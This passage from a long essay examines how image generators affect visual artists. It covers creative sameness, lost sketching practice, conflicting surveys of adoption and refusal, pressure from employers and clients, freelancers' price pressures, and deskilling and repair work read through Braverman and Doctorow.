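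These effects are small, and the site serves hobbyists, who have no client or art director limiting their choices. The measure also counts only novelty, so a bizarre picture can qualify as a frontier work even if nobody wants it. Both studies rely on artists to disclose that they use AI, although Zhou and colleagues calculate that their results would hold even if up to 30 per cent of the supposed non-adopters were secretly using it.

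Some of the sameness comes from the models. Sun (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, found that generators return a limited range of designs, which fits the way they fill gaps in a prompt with whatever is most usual. Users also contribute. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic point out that guides and online communities teach people the same prompt templates, with stock phrases such as "highly detailed" and "cinematic", and that anime, fantasy and game art are especially popular. Zhou and Lee also mention the specially trained versions of models that users share to get a particular style or subject.

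Each user may still be better off, even if users' work becomes more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that people who received ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged better, especially if the writers were less creative to begin with, but the stories were more alike. The same could happen with book covers. Each publisher might get a better cover than it would have otherwise, but a shop full of such covers would look more uniform. Some artists are already trying to keep their work distinct from AI's. Adobe, the design software company, found in 2026 that some creatives drop ideas that AI also produces.

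### Loss of practice

For many artists, sketching is a way of thinking. A quick line is ambiguous, so the person drawing may see something in it that she did not intend. An illustrator sketching a fox for a book cover might notice that its tail looks like a ribbon bookmark, and decide to draw the fox curled up inside a book. An illustrator who types "fox asleep in a library" into an image generator gets a finished tail and has less reason to see anything else in it.

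*Designing Participatory AI* (Inie, Falk and Tanimoto, 2023) reports a written survey of people in creative jobs, conducted in late 2022. It received 23 answers, mostly from people in software-related fields such as interface and game design. One respondent complained that image generators "skip the creative process" and go straight to the result, leaving out exploration and happy accidents, and feared that they might weaken the "creative muscle". Only a few respondents raised this point. Thirteen were more or less entirely excited about AI in their work, and only three said without qualification that they worried about it replacing them. Answers from 23 volunteers cannot establish how common the worry about process and skill is among illustrators, and most respondents had probably had little time with the new tools.

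An experienced illustrator who stops sketching may get worse at it, and a beginner who starts with prompts may never get good at it. Researchers could test the first possibility by having illustrators draw without AI before and after a year of using generators, and comparing them with illustrators who had not used one. They would have to follow students for several years to test the second. None of the studies of visual artists described here did either of these things.

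The case therefore rests on comparisons with other fields. Inie and colleagues compare image generators to calculators in algebra, and ask whether people lose an ability when a machine takes it over or put the freed attention to better use. Another common comparison is with pilots, who need to keep practising flying by hand if they rely on autopilots. These comparisons make a decline in drawing skill plausible, but they don't show how fast it would happen or whether a few hours of sketching a week would prevent it.

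Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) warn in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* that over-reliance on AI may cause "cognitive atrophy", an erosion of thinking skills, in design students, but they did not measure this over time. They built a tool on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, and had nine design students create mascots with it by typing prompts, by drawing sketches for the program to develop, and by adding short written tags to their sketches. Students tended to produce more ideas when they sketched, but they strongly preferred typing. The evidence on variety, originality and quality was inconclusive. A study of nine students is only weak evidence, but if the result holds up, beginners may not choose the practice that helps them most.

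Some evidence suggests, by contrast, that beginners can learn more when they use generative AI. *GenAI-supported project-based product design learning* compared two sections of a product design course, one of which used generative AI at every stage from research to presentation. Students in that section improved more on several measures of learning and in their final course results. However, better results in a course built around AI do not show whether the students could do the same work without it.

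### What generators add, and for whom

The clearest benefit is speed. One designer told Tang and colleagues that a five-day process could probably take three days with a generator, and others valued seeing many styles quickly when deadlines were tight. Another compared the tool to a fast library, where the designer still has to pick out what is useful. But one designer also said it can lead to laziness and a reliance on clichés. Design students quoted in *SuperSkillsStack* (2026) said AI made it easier to get started and widened their pool of ideas. One group found its suggestions generic but useful to agree or disagree with.

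Such reports do not contradict the experiments, because people can find a tool helpful and still produce fewer or less original ideas with it. Lin and Xie's students rated the generator easiest to use but had their lowest scores with it. People's opinions of how much a tool helped are an unreliable guide to their results, just as feeling like the author is an unreliable guide to how much control they had. The gains in the art-sharing study came from artists posting pictures that a generator had drawn for them, which saved the time it takes to finish a picture, whereas the people in the 2024 experiment and Lin and Xie's students still had to sketch every idea by hand.

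Less experienced or less adventurous artists seem to gain in some ways. Zhou and colleagues found that adopters who had explored little beforehand raised their output sharply and so made many more frontier works. The most prolific tenth of adopters made nearly 35 per cent of the group's frontier works before the generators arrived and about 23 per cent by late 2023. The equivalent share among non-adopters stayed above 30 per cent.

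Trained artists still have an advantage when everyone uses the same generator. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, with an average of 22 years in the field, with 49 laypeople of similar education. Both groups wrote prompts for the same image generator, first to copy a picture as closely as possible and then to make something as different from it as they could. The artists' copies were closer to the original, and their new pictures were further from it. When the AI model GPT-4o wrote prompts for the same tasks, it matched the artists at copying and did slightly better on average at making something different, though it never beat the best people.

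Neither group did the tasks without the generator, so the experiment cannot show who gained more from it. It does show that some of what artists know carries over to prompting, even though they drew nothing. The artists had learned to look at pictures over two decades of making them, almost all of it before image generators existed. It may take another decade to find out whether people who learn mainly by prompting develop the same skill.

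## Who uses image generators, who refuses and who is pushed to use them

In the experiments described so far, the researchers told people which tools to use. At work, any of four parties may decide. An illustrator may choose to generate reference pictures for a cover. Her client may generate a picture before she hears of the job, or forbid her to use a generator. If she is on staff, her employer can tell her to use one. The company that makes her drawing software can add a generator in an update, whether or not she wants it. Surveys of AI use tend to mix these cases together, and their results differ widely. In two surveys taken at most about a year apart, 15 per cent of respondents used AI in one and 86 per cent in the other.

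### A survey in which almost everyone refuses

The lower figure comes from *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* by Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University. Between October 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed 378 people who called themselves professional visual artists or had earned income from visual art. They recruited 35 of them through flyers at a convention for professional artists and through artists whom Jiang, also a professional illustrator, trusted to pass the survey on. The other 343 answered an invitation that people in Jiang's network shared on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram, and had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link. No respondents were paid. Of the 372 who answered the relevant questions, 279 earned their living mainly from art and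 218 lived in the United States.

Eighty-eight per cent never used image generators in their work, and 85 per cent never used generative AI of any kind, including text programs such as ChatGPT. Ninety-nine per cent disliked generative AI, 92 per cent of them strongly. Yet 45 per cent came across generated images in their practice every day, and another 25 per cent every week.

Some respondents had tried the tools and given up. One illustrator and designer said the tools never produced usable still images or short animations. Another stopped experimenting with early versions of Midjourney after learning that the developers had used artists' work without permission. Many of those who did use generative AI did so because an employer pressed them to or a client was already using it. Only a handful had chosen to use image generators in their own practice.

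Jiang and colleagues warn that these results may not represent professional artists in general. They told people that the survey was about effects on the workplace, which may have attracted those with strong or negative views and put off those with neutral or positive ones. The survey was in English and spread largely through the contacts of researchers at an American university. About two thirds of respondents identified as LGBTQ+, which also suggests that the sample differs from the profession as a whole.

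The survey could have arrived at 88 per cent even if only 70 per cent of professional artists never use image generators, provided those artists were about three times as likely to answer as the rest. If the true share were 50 per cent, they would have to be about seven times as likely. Artists inviting like-minded artists could easily produce the first imbalance, but the second would take a network skewed heavily towards non-users. The survey is therefore good evidence that refusal is common among some groups of working artists, but not of the exact share.

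The figures are already circulating without these warnings. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which 99 per cent of polled artists disliked AI and 85 per cent "completely refused to use it at all". Jiang and colleagues reported that 85 per cent never used generative AI in their work, a group that includes people who had tried it and found the results too poor.

### Surveys in which almost everyone uses AI

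Photographers, designers and other creative workers gave very different answers to three surveys. VSCO, which sells a platform for photographers, published *Photographers + AI* (2026). Adobe, which makes Photoshop, published *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026), and Creative Boom, an online magazine for creative professionals, published *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026).

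| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Misgivings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly through online networks | 15% use any generative AI, 12% use image generators | 99% dislike generative AI |
| VSCO | 401 photographers, 44% of whom earn nothing from photography | 83% use some form of AI | 42% worry about losing creative control |
| Adobe | 1,433 people in the US and UK, 606 of them creative professionals | 58% of US photo professionals make substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting backgrounds | 46% of US professionals are likely to call AI a threat to their profession |
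| Creative Boom | 882 creative professionals, mainly in the UK and US | 86% use AI tools | 28% think its effect on the industry negative, 58% mixed |

Part of the gap comes from what each survey counted as AI. VSCO's 83 per cent includes photographers who use software to sort thousands of wedding pictures or to write to clients. Sixty-three per cent used general programs such as ChatGPT or Claude, and fewer than 20 per cent used AI tools made for photographers. Because ChatGPT can both write emails and generate pictures, none of these figures shows how many photographers generate images. Creative Boom's 86 per cent doesn't show how many respondents generate images either.

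A survey of video game workers found that far more use generative AI for research or brainstorming than for finished art. GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year* reports that 40 per cent of the 2,600 people in a November 2026 survey by the Game Developers Conference (GDC) used generative AI at work. Seventy-three per cent used it for research or brainstorming and 8 per cent for production art or final game assets. Since 73 per cent is more than 40, these must be shares of the people who used generative AI, which makes the 8 per cent only about 3 per cent of all respondents. Many respondents are programmers or managers who would not make art anyway.

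Different definitions don't explain the whole gap between the two surveys. Jiang and colleagues also asked about generative AI in general, and only 15 per cent of their respondents used it. The 63 per cent of VSCO's photographers who used programs like ChatGPT would have counted as users in the Carnegie Mellon survey, at least if they used them for work. Most of the remaining gap must come from differences in who answered.

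Occupation explains some of the difference between the surveys. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), a companion report on nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, found that 34 per cent of illustrators and artists used AI daily, compared with 41 per cent of graphic designers. Forty-two per cent of illustrators were excited about AI and 25 per cent were sceptical or against it. They were among the most cautious groups, but far less hostile than the artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey. Adobe also excluded anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, though by 2026 this is unlikely to have ruled out many professionals. How the surveys found their respondents probably matters more. The Carnegie Mellon survey spread through artists' own networks, while the others reached people who had less reason to share a view. Creative Boom's respondents may not be typical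 either, since people who answer a magazine's survey are usually its readers.

VSCO and Adobe both gain if creative workers accept AI. VSCO ends its report by declaring that photographers are ready and asking who will build tools for them, and Adobe sells image generators inside its own software. Adobe hid its name from survey respondents, which should have reduced any wish to please it, but a company still chooses the questions and which answers to put first. Adobe lists among its key findings that 84.8 per cent of US creative professionals feel positive about AI, but that figure comes from a question about brainstorming. In the companion report, half of US professionals said they were excited about AI in general.

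VSCO emphasised that only 5 per cent of photographers felt threatened. The six reactions in its survey (excited, hopeful, inspired, curious, sceptical and threatened) add up to about 100 per cent, so each person seems to have picked one first reaction. A photographer who was curious about AI but worried about losing clients may therefore have been counted only as curious. Adobe's 46 per cent is a better guide to how many see a threat, and people in Adobe's survey often held both views.

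Creative Boom concludes that creatives are adopting AI "because they feel they have to". It infers this from the gap between the 86 per cent who use AI tools and the 10 per cent who think AI's overall effect on the industry is positive. But a designer might find a tool useful and still think it bad for the industry. Researchers have to ask about pressure directly to learn how many people feel forced to use AI.

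### Where the pressure comes from

About a third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents said that superiors or clients encouraged them to use generative AI, about a third said that superiors or clients discouraged them from using it, and 32 per cent reported neither. Some who chose "neither" said they had received conflicting messages. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly enforced a ban, while advertising clients were more relaxed.

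According to respondents' written comments, encouragement to use AI came mostly from employers and discouragement mostly from freelance clients, though Jiang and colleagues do not quantify this. One respondent recalled a boss saying that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", even though every department had found that it did some things worse. An animator said the encouragement was so strong it felt mandatory. Freelancers described clients who worried about copyright, quality and their reputation. A scientific illustrator and concept artist called being caught with AI art "a death sentence" for an illustrator in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist them.

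The game industry shows a similar difference between large and small workplaces. 林 (2026), in *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI*, a Taiwanese news report on the GDC survey, writes that 27 per cent of developers at the largest studios felt encouraged or pressured to use generative AI, against 9 per cent in independent teams. Adobe studied American job advertisements for creative professionals in April 2026 and found that 18 per cent of those from medium-sized and large companies asked for AI skills, against 8 per cent from small businesses and sole traders.

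The difference is probably because employers gain more than clients when work gets faster. An employer pays a monthly salary, so it keeps whatever time its staff save. A client who pays a fixed fee for a finished illustration gains much less from the illustrator's saved time. The client also has a good reason to forbid generators, since prompts alone give no copyright in the United States.

Clients who discourage illustrators from using generators may still use generators themselves. One art director told Adobe that her team could use AI for storyboards but could not generate people for final advertisements. Several artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey had received generated pictures from clients as a starting point, and when a client wants to keep the picture, the artist's job becomes repairing it. Clients who have stopped hiring illustrators do not appear in any of the survey's three groups.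 Photographers also have no say when a business that might have hired them uses generated pictures instead. *Slop or savour* (Lok, 2026) describes restaurants in Singapore that use generated pictures of food to save the time and money of a photo shoot.

Shorter deadlines can also push artists to use generators, even when no client has asked for them. A third of the artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey said that clients or employers now expected work sooner, while 65 per cent had seen no change. A film director told Adobe that pitches for commercials now had to be ready in two or three days. Such terms are harder to refuse for artists with little bargaining power, and 57 per cent of the Carnegie Mellon respondents said that generative AI had reduced their individual bargaining power, while 6 per cent said it had increased it. Only 43 of the 378 respondents belonged to a union or similar organisation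 that could negotiate for them.

A new employee may have little choice about using image generators. Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian, says in *Hired to draw, told to prompt* (Azmi, 2026), an article in Singapore's Straits Times, that she joined a textbook publisher as an illustrator after graduating in 2025 but became a "prompt editor" instead. At university, her lecturers had mostly mentioned generative AI to warn students against using it for assignments. The article presents her case as part of a wider change, but she is the only illustrator it describes. Its other evidence covers voice actors, AI radio presenters and national job-loss figures that combine creative workers with those in advertising, marketing and public relations. The article shows that such jobs exist but not how common they are.

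*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how artists stop refusing image generators. The study, from China, followed 17 digital painters, 11 of them professionals, with a questionnaire and an interview every year from 2021 to 2025. The painters rated how positive they were about using generative AI in creative work on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average score fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024, then slipped to 7.6 in 2025. In 2022 they were calling the pictures garbage. By 2024 several said they had no choice but to use AI, because colleagues were sharing AI drafts in group chats and clients might ask why a painter had not used it for concept sketches.

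High scores on that scale did not mean that the painters were content. One game artist used to finish one concept drawing a week, which was fast for her company. By 2025 she was making three a day for almost the same salary. Professionals scored higher than hobbyists, who had no boss or client to satisfy, but Meng and colleagues compared only five professionals with three hobbyists. Four of the 17 painters left the study early, so the later averages may leave out some who disliked AI most or had given up painting.

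D&AD, a British organisation that gives awards for design and advertising, based its *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026) on the views of 197 creative leaders. The production arm of Shutterstock, the stock image company, sponsored the report. D&AD says that leaders are introducing tools they do not fully understand, and that most brands and agencies worry about the ethics of AI but have no written policy. It also says that 70 per cent of agencies have not changed what they charge, although AI has made the work faster, and concludes that clients have received the benefit. That would be true if agencies charge by the hour, because they would bill for fewer hours at the same rate. An agency that charges a fixed price for each job would keep the benefit, much as the Chinese game company did.

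The role of software companies is harder to see in surveys. Photoshop now includes inpainting and other generative tools. One graphic designer in the Carnegie Mellon survey had stopped updating Photoshop and kept having to turn off new features, and an illustrator had stopped using Adobe's programs for fear that a client's work would become training data. Other artists may use such features without thinking of themselves as users of generative AI. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States, found that participants strongly associated the term with programs that take prompts, such as Midjourney and ChatGPT. A retoucher who removes a lamp post with one click could therefore honestly report never using generative AI and still count as a heavy user in Adobe's survey.

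### Using a tool that may replace them

Freelancers in poorer countries are less able to turn down clients, and many sell the kind of simple work that generators do well. Between May and August 2025, Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 25 of them students, who found clients on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and 16, including 13 of those users, said that it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. Use was highest in design and media, where 10 of the 11 freelancers used the tools and seven said that AI was replacing work.

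Of the 16 freelancers who described replacement by AI, 11 thought it would happen to other people or other work, such as beginners, simple banners and logos, or a different sector from their own. A digital marketer said that AI would replace "those who cannot do anything". A web developer thought AI was very bad for graphic design, but that demand for web work remained strong. These freelancers hoped to avoid being replaced by using AI and learning new skills.

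Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an adoption bind. Each freelancer has a reason to adopt generative AI, but once competitors and clients have it too, the work looks easier and its price falls. In an invented example, ten freelancers each draw two logos a day at five dollars apiece, earning ten dollars a day. One starts using a generator, makes eight logos a day and earns 40 dollars, taking orders from the others. The others then adopt it too. Together they can make 80 logos a day, but clients still want 20, so the freelancers underbid each other until the price is two dollars. Each now sells two logos a day and earns four dollars. Anyone who goes back to drawing by hand works all day and earns no more. If lower prices raised demand to 50 logos a day, each freelancer would earn ten dollars again, so the outcome depends on how much demand grows.

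In Hasan's interviews, a former graphic designer said that his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charged one to three. He mainly blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid everyone else, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. A freelancer in marketing said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too". Clients could lower their offers by saying this, whether or not they used AI.

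The evidence for the bind is still thin. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan found the participants through personal networks and Facebook groups, and knew the clients' side only from the freelancers' accounts. He coded the answers alone after a language model had done a first pass. He presents the bind as a proposition for others to test with data on prices.

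### Refusing, and the case for adopting

Some artists refuse image generators on principle and others for business reasons. An illustrator and comics artist in the Carnegie Mellon survey chose clients partly because they valued work made without AI. Other respondents sold at conventions that ban generated pictures, or said the spread of AI art had brought them more customers. Taylor and colleagues describe refusal among queer artists as collective resistance that takes continuing effort. Eight of their 15 interviewees never used generative AI and six rarely did, but the researchers recruited on Reddit and Twitter and heard mostly from sceptics.

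Workers who refuse together usually gain power by withholding something the employer can't easily get elsewhere. Clients can generate images without an illustrator, so refusing to use a generator can do little against a restaurant that only wants a cheap picture of noodles. Refusal can work where buyers want a person's work or need an image they can own, and where art directors, publishers and convention organisers enforce a rule against generators. Artists in these markets support each other by refusing, because buyers' confidence that the work is human-made depends on most artists doing so.

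Artists who argue for adoption often accept the ethical objections. Senonez (2026), in *DISCONNECTION*, an essay for fellow illustrators, calls the fight against AI justified and accuses developers of plundering copyrights. He expects AI to speed up the trade without wiping it out, as publishers use it for drafts and layouts and editors shorten deadlines. He thinks illustrators who have refused even to test it will be unable to keep up, so a refusal meant to protect them would push them out of the market. He does not claim that this is about to happen, and the Carnegie Mellon figures suggest that most artists have not yet seen shorter deadlines. Publishers that ban AI also weaken his argument, because an illustrator who adopts it could lose commissions from them. Hasan's bind also suggests that speed protects an illustrator only until everyone else is equally fast.

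Some photographers argue instead that AI frees time for the work they enjoy. Kenna Hartman told VSCO that it speeds up organising files and parts of editing, which leaves more attention for the creative side. Riddle Song spends less time on technical matters and more on testing and refining ideas. VSCO chose these photographers, who have profiles on its platform, but the benefit they describe is believable, since 49 per cent of those surveyed spent between a quarter and half of their photography time on mundane tasks. The argument is stronger for sorting and paperwork than for generating pictures, which can take over the decisions an artist wants more time for.

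Some of the Chinese painters tried to use the tools while still making those decisions themselves. One always drew certain parts herself, such as a character's face, because she felt her identity remained there. Another sketched by hand, let AI add the colour and then corrected the result.

Artists at the start of their careers have the least freedom to choose between these positions. An established illustrator can look for publishers who forbid generative AI, but Ain Moses was in her first job. In Adobe's companion report, 39 per cent of US creative professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about AI, compared with 54 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. Some young people who avoided it said they learned through mistakes and that AI skipped that part. Yet in a separate Adobe survey of people training for creative jobs, 77 per cent of the Americans considered generative AI very or extremely important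 to their future careers.

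## Whether artists become operators of someone else's outputs

Ain Moses, the Malaysian illustrator whose first employer turned her into a "prompt editor", kept a job in publishing but lost the one she had trained for. Some critics of image generators expect many more artists to end up in her position. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The generator makes most of the choices that a viewer can see, such as the pose, the light and the line.
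2. The client or employer supplies the starting image and sets the pace.
3. The artist selects among the results, corrects the mistakes and takes the blame for whatever is still wrong.
4. The artist therefore has responsibility for the picture without control over it.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same job. An illustrator who generates ten foxes for her own use and then draws an eleventh still decides the pose and the light. An illustrator with a domineering art director can lose control of her work without a generator. The premise about visible choices is the easiest to accept, since a short prompt leaves most of the picture to chance and the training data, although an artist with finer controls can make many of those choices herself. The premises about the client and the blame concern ways of organising work that existed well before image generators.

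### Deskilling and the reverse centaur

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, wrote the classic account of deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Employers deskill a skilled job by breaking it into parts, giving the planning to managers or specialists, and leaving workers with steps that need less skill. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution and traced it to Frederick Taylor, an engineer who advised factories to collect what their craftsmen knew, move the planning into an office, and give each worker detailed instructions.

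Employers save money by separating the ideas from the drawing because they then pay skilled wages for fewer hours. Suppose an illustrator charges £50 an hour and spends three hours on ideas for a cover and seven on the drawing, for a total of £500. If the publisher pays her only for the ideas and gives the drawing to someone who charges £20 an hour, the cover costs £150 plus £140, or £290. Braverman took this reasoning from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. An image generator reduces the £140 to almost nothing, and the publisher also saves the £150 if an editor comes up with the idea.

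Braverman's account doesn't fit illustration perfectly. In the factories he described, the planning office gained the control that craftsmen lost, because its staff decided each step. An editor who types twelve words has not decided how the fox lies or how thick the lines are, so the illustrator loses those decisions without anyone else gaining them. The science fiction writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2024), in *AI “Art” and Uncanniness*, says that a generator's aesthetic choices "aren't choices, they're averages". Most illustrators are also freelancers who sell a finished picture, so nobody supervises how they work. Clients control them mainly through the brief, and a generated picture used as a brief leaves them much less freedom than a written one.

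In *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021), Doctorow explains that automation theorists call a person and a machine a centaur when they do more together than either could alone, like a chess grandmaster paired with software. He calls a person who serves as the machine's assistant a "reverse centaur". *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (Doctorow, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the van monitor the driver's eyes and mouth, and the company needs a human mostly because the van cannot drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

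Doctorow adds the matter of blame, which is not central to Braverman's account of deskilling. He borrows Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink" to describe a worker whose real function is to take the blame when the machine is wrong. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow applies it to a freelance writer whose summer reading list, published by Hearst in 2025, recommended books that a chatbot had made up. The freelancer was almost the sole author of a 64-page supplement. A journalist who had compiled similar lists as an intern recalled working in a team of three, supported by an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. Doctorow does not know whether anyone ordered the freelancer to use AI, but argues that nobody could have done so much work without it.

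An illustrator could be in a similar position, because contracts often require illustrators to promise that their work is original and infringes nobody's copyright. If she promises this about a generated fox that she has only touched up, she is vouching for lines she did not draw and whose sources she cannot check. She also risks her reputation, since some art directors blacklist anyone they catch with AI art. The surveys of artists described so far did not measure how often illustrators take the blame for a client's generated picture, so this premise rests on less evidence than the others.

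Better generators may make it harder for artists to avoid blame for the mistakes they are supposed to catch. Doctorow points out that people are bad at staying alert for rare events, which is why airport screeners find water bottles easily but miss the guns that testers smuggle past them. An illustrator checking pictures in which half the hands have six fingers will look closely at the hands. If only one hand in 500 is wrong, she will probably stop looking, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler, such as a uniform from the wrong decade.

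### Repair work

All three premises are most likely to be true of repair work, and clients are advertising more of it. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarises figures Freelancer.com gave the Guardian in September 2026. Listings for correcting AI-generated work rose 87 per cent between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide. Graphic design was the largest category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Upwork reported 70 per cent more such jobs than a year earlier, and Fiverr said searches for "AI cleanup" had grown more than twentyfold since 2023.

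Growth reported by three marketplaces makes the trend believable, but the count of 10,760 is rough. It includes listings with phrases such as "correct AI" and "AI hallucination", and the second is more likely to refer to a false statement in a text than to a bad drawing. It would also miss a client who asks someone to fix the hands in a picture. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025. The count of 10,760 is small by comparison, at about half of one per cent of that number, though the two figures come from different marketplaces.

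The Guardian's interviews are more informative about what the jobs are like. A client offered Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, about $500 to repair 13 to 15 generated pictures for a children's book, and expected each to take about 15 minutes. Van Linda, who charges $65 an hour, turned the job down. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours in Photoshop on each card of a tarot deck of roughly 100 generated images, correcting extra fingers and a figure with two left feet. Applying different times to Van Linda's offer, with 14 pictures, shows what the two sides disagreed about:

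| Time per picture | Total time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, the client's estimate | 3.5 hours | $143 |
| 33 minutes | 7.7 hours | $65, Van Linda's rate |
| 2 hours, McConnell's quicker cards | 28 hours | $18 |
| 3 hours, McConnell's slower cards | 42 hours | $12 |

The client's offer was generous if the estimate was right, but close to an insult if the pictures were as bad as McConnell's. When a picture looks nearly finished, clients budget for the little that seems to be missing. Matt Barrie, Freelancer.com's chief executive, said that many of them are small companies that use AI for a first version, and that preparing it for commercial use can take up all the time and money they saved. Office workers call the same problem "workslop". A definition posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes it as AI-generated content that passes for good work but leaves the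 recipient to interpret, correct or redo it. An illustrator can at least charge for the correction if she can persuade the client that it will take hours.

Round numbers make it easier to compare the loss of pay and the loss of control in repair work. Suppose a publisher offers an illustrator either £500 to draw the fox cover, which takes her 10 hours, or £200 to repair a generated one, which takes her 6. The publisher has already settled the subject and format, leaving nine visible decisions: the pose, framing, light, colours, line, face, paws, bookshelves and amount of solid black. She makes all nine if she draws the cover, but in the generated one the publisher likes everything except the face and paws.

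| | Original illustration | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | £500 | £200 |
| Hours | 10 | 6 |
| Pay per hour | £50 | £33 |
| Visible decisions left to her | 9 | 2 |

The repair pays a third less per hour and leaves her less than a quarter of the decisions. The two she still makes are partly constrained, because the new face has to match lines she did not draw. The fee would have to rise to £300 for her to earn £50 an hour. At £400 she would earn £67 an hour, more than for the original illustration, but would still make only two decisions. The original illustration may also bring in licence fees for years, whereas she can claim copyright only in the parts of the repaired picture she drew.

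She may still be right to take the repair. If she has one original commission this week and 30 empty hours, five repairs would raise her income from £500 to £1,500. Van Linda could refuse because he had other clients, and he says some people unhappy with their AI results have since paid him to draw by hand. Freelancer.com reported an average of 54 bids per project in 2025, so a client who is refused can usually ask someone else.

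Data from Upwork suggest that being responsible for a result can help freelancers if they also control how to reach it. Huxiu reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production was 90 per cent higher than a year earlier, while average earnings per contract were 13 per cent lower, so total earnings must have risen by about 65 per cent. The category covers much more than repairs, and the lower average may reflect smaller jobs as well as worse pay. Income from basic AI tasks fell by 28 per cent, while the volume of expert services that use AI grew by 72 per cent. Huxiu's example is a senior marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and charged 20 per cent more per hour. The consultant decides what each client needs and answers for the outcome, rather than correcting mistakes in someone else's half-finished work.

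People in other creative trades describe fixing AI output as a loss of status as well as income. Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, quotes a copywriter who went from feeling valuable to "being relegated to someone who edits AI". The quotation comes from the journalist Brian Merchant's series AI Killed My Job, which is unlikely to attract contributions from copywriters who enjoy editing AI output, but the complaint closely resembles the one artists make.

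Repair work may not last. Lisa, a Spanish graphic designer who spoke to the Guardian, expects AI to match her in logo and packaging design within "another year or two". McConnell thinks someone will still have to "babysit" it to catch mistakes an untrained eye would miss. The late 2026 generators let a client fix a hand by typing a request, so repair jobs like the tarot deck will probably become rarer.

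### Generated briefs and human washing

Several artists told the Carnegie Mellon researchers that some clients send a generated picture before the illustrator has drawn anything. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports that the Association of Illustrators also found its members complaining of "changing briefs and pressure on the way they work", though that phrase could cover other changes.

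A generated picture can improve a brief. Many clients cannot say what they want until they see it, which is one reason illustrators make roughs. An editor who generates a dozen pictures of a fox for a book cover may discover that he wants a night scene with one lamp, and the illustrator can start from there instead of learning this in the third round of changes. People tend to copy features of an example without noticing, but she still keeps most of her control over the design unless the editor or the others who approve the cover are already attached to the picture.

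The dispute over who counts as the author of a generated picture also bears on how much control the illustrator has. An editor who has repeatedly refined the picture, as Mei says users do, has already made some of the illustrator's decisions and may defend them. An editor who typed one line and took the second result cares about the fox and perhaps the lamp, but has probably never thought about the bookshelves. An illustrator who receives a generated brief can therefore regain some control by asking the editor which parts he chose himself.

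Other clients are happy with a generated work and hire a creative professional to remake it. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*, published on 4 December 2026, describes this happening with images, music and designs. One company, Art & See, turns customers' generated images into physical art. The article links the practice to "human washing", in which brands profit from the growing appeal of human craft, sometimes by disguising their own use of AI. The term is a better fit for a company that hides a generated design behind an artist's brushwork than for someone who wants a painting for the living room.

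A painter who recreates a generated image has nothing to correct, and she uses more of her manual skill than someone doing repairs in Photoshop, because she mixes the colours and makes every brushstroke. But she no longer invents the picture. This is almost exactly Braverman's separation of conception from execution, except that the execution remains skilled. Visual artists have worked this way before. In the 1860s the Dalziel brothers' firm engraved John Tenniel's drawings for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* onto wood for printing, which took great skill although Tenniel had designed the pictures. Many portrait painters today work from a customer's photograph of a child or a dog.

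Whether the painter has lost anything depends on what the customer would otherwise have bought. A customer who would never have commissioned a painting brings her new income, and she can keep her own ideas for other work. A brand that used to ask her for a design and now asks her to copy one has taken away the part of the job where she made the most decisions. TechRadar's evidence is one journalist's observation and one company, so it can't show which case is more common. She is most clearly open to blame when a brand uses her to disguise a generated design, because customers who find out may feel that she deceived them too.

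### Photographers, art directors and Pollock

The strongest replies to the operator argument come from art forms in which people have always worked by directing, selecting or accepting accidents.

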